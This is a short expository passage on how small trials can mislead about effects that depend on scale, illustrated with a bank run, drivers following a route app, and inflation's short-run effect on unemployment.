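A small trial can also mislead about effects that depend on how many people are involved. If the bank frightens all 100 depositors in its trial, it repays them easily and nothing else happens, but if it frightens all 10,000, it fails. A trial can mislead in the same way about the two roads, where the only driver to follow the app's advice saves 10 minutes, and about a central bank whose higher inflation lowers unemployment for the first few months.
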